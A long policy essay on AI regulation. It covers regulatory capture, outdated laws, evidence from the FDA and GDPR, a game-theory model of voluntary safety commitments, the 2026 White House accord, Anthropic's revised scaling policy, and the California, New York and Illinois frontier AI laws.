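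Governments may still be bad at collecting it. Ball points out that public agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and that good AI oversight will probably require AI. He also doubts that Congress would pay for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export controls on AI chips, which have support in both parties, yet in 2025 it was short of money and ran on outdated computer systems. Ball is less pessimistic about staffing, because the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts hired able experts. The British institute's work on Mythos Preview supports his view.

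Courts also have a knowledge problem. Dickinson prefers them to legislatures partly because each side in a lawsuit tries hard to prove its case. Ball replies that if liability comes first, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real standards for AI, in whatever order the lawsuits arrive. Courts also learn from accidents only after they happen, which helps little if the first one is a catastrophe.

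The premise is true of only some rules. It is a strong objection to detailed instructions for every use of AI, but a weak one to giving officials access to a few companies to test for a few dangerous abilities.

### Who would capture the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, or some other organised interest. The economist George Stigler held that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. Capture doesn't require bribery. A company may have billions of dollars at stake in a rule that costs each voter a few cents, so the company hires lobbyists and the voters ignore it. In a technical field, officials also have to ask the companies how their products work. The companies can then recommend their current practices as the standard, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to meet it.

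Dickinson finds the pattern in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, had funded a privacy ballot initiative that legislators expected voters to approve. The legislature hurriedly passed its own law to preempt it. Industry lobbyists supplied some of the wording and advice, and they softened the requirements. Large companies could also afford to comply more easily than small ones.

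He concedes that the law still expanded Californians' privacy rights and encouraged other places to consider similar laws. The lobbyists mostly weakened the law, which is a reason to expect less from regulation but hardly a reason to prefer none. A Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages is a better example of regulation that protects large companies. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, withdrew from the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it lacked the means to comply.

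Ball worries less about the technology companies, which he thinks have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, than about the groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and the media. These are among the most powerful interest groups in America, and a regulator with authority over general-purpose models would give them all one place to lobby. They could ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work, as a bill in Nevada proposed. Such a rule can look like a safety measure while it protects the professionals' income. Ball accepts that these groups have every right to argue for their interests, but he wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts in the open, rather than an agency whose job is supposed to be technical.

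This danger depends on what the law allows the regulator to consider. An agency with power only over weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could not lawfully require that a lawyer check every AI-written contract. The professions could lobby to widen its powers, but they can already lobby legislatures, as the Nevada bill shows. Ball acknowledges that these pressures will arise under any approach to AI, though he thinks a central regulator would make them worse.

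Private overseers can also be captured. An auditor who depends on an AI company's fees has a reason to be lenient, and companies that can choose their overseer may choose the least demanding one. Ball calls independence from industry a key challenge for the private regulators he proposes, because they would have to recruit some of their experts from AI companies, and those experts might still have a financial interest in their former employers. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design any overseer carefully, whether public or private. It is a stronger argument for courts than for auditors, since a company can't lobby a judge the way it lobbies an agency.

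The government may also abuse a regulator's powers. Dickinson recalls that the English Crown at first punished writers and printers of seditious works after publication. Many copies were already in circulation by the time officials caught them, so the Crown began to license printers and require approval for every book. The case for licensing AI models before anyone can copy them rests on the same reasoning. That reasoning was sound, but the Crown also used the licences to silence its critics. Modern agencies choose their targets too, and Dickinson cites accusations that the tax authorities under President Obama and the Education Department under President Trump were politically biased. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which relied on an undisclosed standard, suggests that this danger exists even without a licensing law.

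### Rules that outlast their purpose

Dickinson's main example of a law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986, when few people used computers, to catch skilled criminals who broke into sensitive ones. The Act made it a crime to enter such a computer without permission or to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended the law to essentially any machine connected to the internet. The Act also lets victims sue.

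Computers then became widespread. Employers typically had policies on how staff could use them, and an employee who broke the policy by checking personal email had arguably exceeded authorised access. Companies began to use a law against hacking in ordinary disputes, and prosecutors could choose among a vast number of possible offenders. Lower courts disagreed about the wording for years. The Supreme Court ruled on the question in 2021, in the case of Van Buren, a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. He had permission to use the database, but only for work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. It warned that the government's reading could have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

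This ruling came 35 years after the Act, which supports the claim that a bad law is hard to undo. But the case also counts against Dickinson's remedy. He recommends broad standards, such as reasonableness, over precise rules when technology is changing quickly, because courts can adapt a standard to new facts. This law caused trouble because its wording was broad and the courts took decades to clarify it. Dickinson notes that drivers generally prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on driving unreasonably fast. Montana tried the vaguer approach for only three years, from 1995 to 1998.

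The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in the opposite way, by being too narrow. Record companies feared digital tape, which could make perfect copies of music. The Act required every "digital audio recording device" to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and made manufacturers pay royalties. It defined these devices as machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which left out computers. Soon afterwards, people learned to compress music files to about a twelfth of their size and share them over the internet. Winter and Bullock cite the Act as a failed attempt to regulate in advance, and contrast it with the government's more successful decision to leave the early internet largely alone.

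The record companies went to court to stop the Rio, a portable player about the size of a cassette that held an hour of music. They lost because the Rio copied songs from a computer's hard drive, which the Audio Home Recording Act did not count as a music recording. A lower court had said that any device could escape the law by passing music through a computer. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999), writing for the appeal court, accepted that this might be true but concluded that Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. According to a Senate report, the Act would not cover a typical personal computer. Another appeal court later rejected a broader reading of the Act that could have covered laptops and smartphones, according to *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, a post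 on DisCo, a technology industry blog.

Congress knew about computers but did not foresee that they would become the main way to copy music. The mistake did limited damage because the law was narrow enough that the new technology could develop outside it. A narrow AI law could also become irrelevant, but a broad one might, like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit conduct that nobody had meant to forbid.

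Regulators can revise their rules without waiting for Congress or the Supreme Court, but they are often slow. An American agency has to analyse the effects of a new rule, invite comments and prepare for lawsuits, and Dickinson argues that these steps have become so burdensome that agencies avoid making rules. Executive orders can be undone quickly. President Biden issued one on AI in 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as Koonin recounts. Legislators can give a law an expiry date, as Hawley and Blumenthal did with their seven-year testing programme.

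Failing to regulate can also have irreversible effects. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if it takes years, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The rigidity of rules is a good reason to give them expiry dates and regular reviews, but a much weaker reason to have no rules for the few releases that would be impossible to reverse.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

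Both sides cite nuclear technology. Critics of regulation point to the costly rules on reactors, which may have led to many deaths. But as Winter and Bullock observe, almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons.

The dispute is then over whether AI is more like nuclear reactors or nuclear weapons. If it remains a useful and fairly ordinary product, reactors are the better comparison, and heavy regulation will mostly delay its benefits. If a model could give its user something like the power of a weapon, leaving it to the market would be reckless. Winter and Bullock infer that people who reject all new regulation usually assume, perhaps without saying so, that AI will not become that powerful. They add that it would probably have been foolish to write detailed rules on nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them.

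Koonin thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can see, while a model is a file. Most countries also lose little by giving up nuclear weapons, whereas giving up advanced AI would mean losing better medical diagnosis and faster drug development. These are strong objections to a worldwide ban, but they matter less for domestic rules, because a government already knows which large companies in its territory build frontier models. AI also differs from both reactors and bombs in that a single model can do both useful and dangerous work, so a regulator can't simply permit one product and forbid another. It would have to control particular abilities or decide who may use them.

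### Costs and benefits in other industries

Regulators have a reason to be too cautious. The public blames the US Food and Drug Administration if it approves a harmful drug, but when it delays a good one, the patients who die waiting are hard to identify and few people notice. Dickinson thinks this helps explain why the agency is so strict, and an AI regulator would face the same temptation.

Medical devices provide a way to measure how much heavy regulation holds back innovation. The FDA sorts them into three classes by risk, and Class III devices face the most demanding review. The agency sometimes moves an established type of device into a lower class with lighter review. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses FDA records, patents and insurance claims to compare device types that were moved with types that were not. Lighter review led to more and better inventions, especially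 from small and inexperienced companies, and brought new competitors into the market.

The effects were large. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports that after devices moved from Class III to Class II, companies filed about 15 more patents a year for each device type, from a starting level of 8, and introduced 2.3 more new devices a year, from 0.5. The results on prices are less settled. Rogers's ProMarket article on the research, *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), reported a fall of roughly 35%, while the version Fiedler discussed found little change in the prices of procedures using the devices. The 2025 version again finds a fall.

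Serious injuries and other severe events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced greater liability. This suggests that technical standards and the threat of lawsuits had partly replaced advance review. Fiedler had described the earlier safety results as mixed and somewhat noisy, so the decline is less certain than the rise in innovation.

This study is the best evidence for lighter oversight, but it covers products that doctors had already used for years. In slides on the research, Rogers calls the case for rules before release compelling for radical, high-risk technologies and less clear for established or low-risk ones. Frontier AI models are closer to the radical, high-risk kind. The study supports relaxing advance review once a type of model is well understood, but it gives little support for skipping that review when a model has new and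 dangerous abilities.

European privacy law provides a second measurement of regulation's effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. It found that the law drove about a third of the available apps out of the store and halved the rate at which new ones entered. The study's economic model estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run, not counting any benefit from greater privacy. NBER's summary of the research, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive. It also reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, so the losses included apps that people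 would have wanted.

The GDPR applies to hobbyists as well as to Google, and the cost of compliance weighs most on people with little revenue. A law that covered only the largest AI developers would not burden small companies as directly.

Many people go further and blame regulation for Europe's failure to produce technology companies as large as America's. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes the gap mainly to Europe's fragmented market, scarcer investment, harsh treatment of bankruptcy and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Google and Amazon were dominant long before the GDPR took effect, which supports her argument. The app study is compatible with it, since a law can destroy many small products without being the main reason Europe lacks a company the size of Google.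 Bradford doesn't think all regulation is harmless, and Dickinson cites her discussion of how hasty rules can lock in early designs.

Evidence of regulation's benefits is harder to collect, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. California came close to a proper experiment by choosing some workplaces for safety inspections at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told Congress. Because the choice was random, these differences are unlikely to reflect inspectors picking unusual companies. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

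These inspectors checked for familiar dangers against binding standards, and injuries were common enough to count. An AI inspector would have less settled standards to apply and would be trying to prevent disasters too rare to measure in a similar study. The result still shows that inspection backed by legal force need not seriously damage business. It also fits the research on medical devices, where the burden came from making companies wait for permission to sell. California's inspectors visited workplaces that were already operating, so businesses did not have to wait for them.

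## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The case against heavy regulation depends on lighter measures providing most of the same benefits. The lightest is a voluntary commitment. A company announces that it will test its models, withhold any that are too dangerous or hire an auditor, but no law compels it to follow through.

An AI company might keep a voluntary commitment even though the law doesn't require it to. Customers, investors and staff may leave a company they catch breaking a promise. If rivals have made the same promise, the company can keep it without losing customers to them. Companies also hope that good behaviour will persuade legislators not to regulate them.

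Each of these pressures works only under certain conditions. A company's reputation suffers only if the promise was specific enough to break and outsiders can tell that the company broke it. A rival's promise reassures a company only if the company believes it. The prospect of a law influences companies only while the law looks likely to pass.

### Two companies and one promise

Suppose companies A and B each promise to spend three months testing every new model before release. Testing delays revenue, but an accident at either company would scare customers away from both. The table shows their expected profits in billions of dollars, allowing for accidents, with A's profit first.

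| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| A breaks its promise | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 6 by skipping the tests, so A tests. If B skips them, A earns 1 by testing, because B takes its customers while it waits, and 4 by skipping them too. Each company therefore wants to keep the promise only if the other does, even though both earn more when both test than when neither does.

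Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each made a promise. A's payoff is 8 if both keep their promises, 1 if only A does, 6 if only B does, and 4 if neither does. If A believes B will keep its promise with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for keeping its own promise and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) for breaking it. Keeping it is better for A only if *p* is above 0.6. If A thinks B is equally likely to keep or break its promise, A will therefore break its own, even though it would prefer that both companies keep theirs.

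Voluntary commitments are harder to sustain when a company has more rivals. Suppose company A has five rivals, each with a 90% chance of keeping its commitment independently of the others, and a single rival breaking its commitment is enough to take A's customers. The chance that all five keep their commitments is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is just too low for A to keep its own.

An auditor could help by showing each company what the other is doing, which raises *p*. A penalty for breaking the promise reduces how confident A needs to be in B. With a penalty of 1, A needs to be only 40% confident, and with a penalty above 3, A will keep the promise whatever B does.

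The promise is much weaker if moving first is very valuable. If A could earn 9 instead of 6 by skipping the tests while B waited, A would cheat even if it were certain of B's honesty. Reassurance would then be useless, and only a penalty would work. People who trust voluntary commitments tend to assume that reassurance is enough for AI companies. Those who think the first company to reach AGI will win nearly everything have reason to assume that a penalty is needed.

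### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

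The accord's text, quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. It set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House's list of companies that day named SpaceX in place of xAI.

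| Layer | Promise made in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
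| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so a company that ignores the accord will face no fine under it.

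The dates are still useful because they let people check otherwise vague promises. In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, and the accord leaves the companies to work out those standards. The promise about the board is even weaker, since each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

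In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, with no promise to publish them. The accord may therefore do little to reassure rivals, which is the main benefit an audit could have in the example of A and B.

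The signers and their allies disagree about what comes next. According to the document, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

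If the companies expect Sacks's reading to prevail, they have little to fear from Congress and less reason to do more than the minimum. The president opposes federal legislation, although the Congress elected in November is more open to it.

### Testing by consent

The federal government also relies on companies' consent to test their models. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models to assess their risks. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Such agreements let officials test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account, but do not give them the power to block its release.

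An executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded this approach. It set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that developers could decline to take part. The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to form a voluntary clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws.

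An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, which the final order cut to 30. Trump postponed signing the draft after objections from industry, according to PPC Land. Sacks had called him to warn that the measure would slow innovation and help China, according to press reports summarised by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went over the resulting testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

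Thirty days is a substantial amount of time for a voluntary test. Senator Warner's July bill would have required 21 days, and his September bill 45. But a developer in a hurry can skip a voluntary test, unlike one required by law, and the developers in the greatest hurry may be those that most need testing.

Companies may be less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. The Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed this order, and other developers may now decide that it is safer to volunteer. The government gains their cooperation, but the pressure comes from export powers that Congress did not design for reviewing AI models.

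### How earlier promises fared

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated images. Apple joined in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 items, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company got one point for an item only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

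The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the paper's individual company scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the study counted only public evidence and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the security points, so the others could probably have said more. The average may overstate how well the companies did. Most of them scored full marks on watermarking, many because they made no images or audio to watermark.

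Vague wording was a problem throughout. The companies had promised, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Two researchers independently scored every item and disagreed on about a quarter, partly because they could not tell what the promises required. This vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to punish a company for breaking a promise.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they probably would have done anyway because it helps sell the product. Good security costs money and attracts less praise. The results fit the idea that companies keep promises most reliably when doing so is already in their interest.

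Leading developers made more precise promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and for others to check, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the companies had published no framework as of November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund still counted no more than twelve published frameworks in early 2026.

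The existing frameworks commit companies to fairly little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a company may behave better than its framework requires. But many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which let the company decide later whether to act.

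Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August its framework said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications.

The scores suggest that the White House accord commits most of its signers to something new. None of the six scored above 25% on internal audits, and only OpenAI's framework gave a board committee a clear role in overseeing risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had made substantial commitments to outside review, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had made almost none. None of the twelve listed companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and the accord doesn't include that promise either.

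### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

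On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that no longer promises a pause. It kept its existing safeguards and said it would maintain them whatever its rivals did. But it turned several stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. In exchange it promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals it would grade itself against.

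Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the company said that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it said that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

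These reasons reflected a worry about competitors. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Company A is in the same position when it expects company B to cheat.

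Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were now worthless, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were more sympathetic, though they too had disliked the change at first. They noted that, since its second version, the old policy had included a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. The promise had never been as firm as it sounded, and Anthropic had not corrected people who believed it was firm.

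They also pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They added that if the real problem is competition, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

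That last criticism is difficult to answer. Anthropic's explanation is, in effect, that a careful company can't sustain the strongest safeguards unless its rivals adopt them too. A binding rule is the most obvious way to make them do so, at least among companies in the same country.

But only six weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and said that the policy had not required this. The new version had removed the old one's references to cyber operations. Anthropic had dropped a promise it thought too burdensome to keep, then made a real sacrifice it had never promised. A company may do less or more than its written commitments suggest, which is a problem for outsiders who have little else to go on.

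### First drafts of later laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this record and still think the commitments are worthwhile. Legislators don't know in advance which safety measures work, a problem that critics of regulation raise. If companies try some measures first, a later law can copy the successful ones.

Voluntary commitments have already shaped later commitments and rules several times. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that companies at the Seoul summit drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted earlier. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, built on the 2023 commitments, according to the White House (2024). Anthropic says that its policy and others like it helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice.

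Voluntary commitments also show which measures are feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on each of their criteria would score 54%, three times the median. A legislator who wanted to require one of those measures could point to a company that had already agreed to it, which would make it hard for rivals to argue that the measure was impossible.

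But a law copied from company policies will share their gaps. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained no commitment to look for dangers not yet identified, and none clearly defined how much risk was too much. Companies also have a reason to promise less when a law penalizes them for breaking their own policies, as California's now does.

Companies are least likely to keep their most burdensome promises long enough for anyone to copy them. American states wrote the published safety frameworks into law, but not the promise to pause. The company best known for making that promise has since withdrawn it.

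## Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

A company that voluntarily publishes a safety framework can later weaken it, ignore it or take it down. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report some information to state officials in confidence. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the three laws focus on transparency and reporting rather than on restricting how companies develop and release models.

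Public disclosures, confidential reports and outside audits reveal different things. Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. With one model, its staff run out of time, skip the hardest half of the tests and conclude that the model is safe.

If a company only has to publish its policy and a summary of its test results, the public will see a sensible promise and a reassuring result. Publication still has some value, because researchers can compare the policy with those of rival companies and notice if next year's version is weaker. But the company can't publish everything, because details of its tests and safeguards would help people get round them.

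A confidential report can include those details, and an official who reads it might ask why the number of tests has halved. The official can do this only if the company reported the number and the agency employs someone who understands it.

An auditor could review the test records, interview staff and find that half the tests are missing. But an auditor usually has no power to stop a release, and an annual audit may take place months after one. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own policy, a company that never promised the tests would pass.

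### "Trust but verify"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then asked three experts to help the state find a better approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the working group's answer, "trust but verify". The report took no position on any bill, but the legislature cited it three months later in the text of SB 53.

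They reason that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so a government should use that knowledge. But developers also profit from the models, so someone independent should check their claims.

The report's main example is tobacco. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed that it was harmful, but in public they stressed the uncertainty. When the United States first required a warning on cigarette packets in 1966, the companies successfully lobbied to keep it to one mild line. Lawsuits eventually exposed what they had known, and the 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly described such predictions as speculative.

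In both industries, companies knew about a danger and hid it. A duty to disclose their research would have exposed them sooner, but it would do much less about a danger that a developer has not found. Bommasani and colleagues also want independent researchers to test models, since thousands of outsiders will try things that a company's staff would not think of. Many companies' terms of service forbid this kind of testing, and a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, or legal protection for people who test models in good faith. None of the three state laws includes one.

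The report's historical examples can also support stronger regulation than it recommends. Its three examples of successful policy are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, and in each case the government set binding requirements for the product instead of relying on disclosure. The best reply is that builders learned how to build safe staircases through long trial and error, whereas nobody has comparable experience with frontier AI yet, and disclosure is a way to get it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a source of evidence for later regulation.

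### The three state laws

The three laws share most of their definitions, according to the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (also known as SB 315). They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers of such models, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

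| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit report |
| Large developers must tell the state in confidence | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same |
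| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
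| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

A framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it protects model weights and how it manages the dangers of using models internally. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

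None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. The company decides how dangerous a model must be before it takes precautions, and what those precautions are. It can release a new model the same day it publishes the report on it. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore abandon a promise, as Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause.

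Unlike voluntary frameworks, the laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A campaign like the tobacco industry's would be illegal if it concerned a catastrophic risk.

An earlier draft of California's law would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law requires no audit, and developers need only describe how they approach each subject. New York's legislature also weakened its act, which originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

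The remaining penalties are small for companies of this size. Even the smallest of the large developers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest fine for a first violation. The EU's maximum for the same company would be roughly fifteen times higher. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would also embarrass the company. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents too, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

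Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them part of a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they have effectively created a national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the different reporting deadlines a marked departure from California's law. In practice, a company can satisfy all three states by meeting the shortest deadline and commissioning the Illinois audit, so the differences are probably more of a nuisance than a serious burden. The differences could grow, because New York's new AI office can write further reporting rules.

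California and New York may let developers meet state incident-reporting requirements by complying with equivalent federal ones. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a company's published report is misleading long before an auditor does. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, tell the employee every month what they are doing about the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

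The law also helps employees who go to court. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

These rules fill one gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so safety staff who report a breach are protected.

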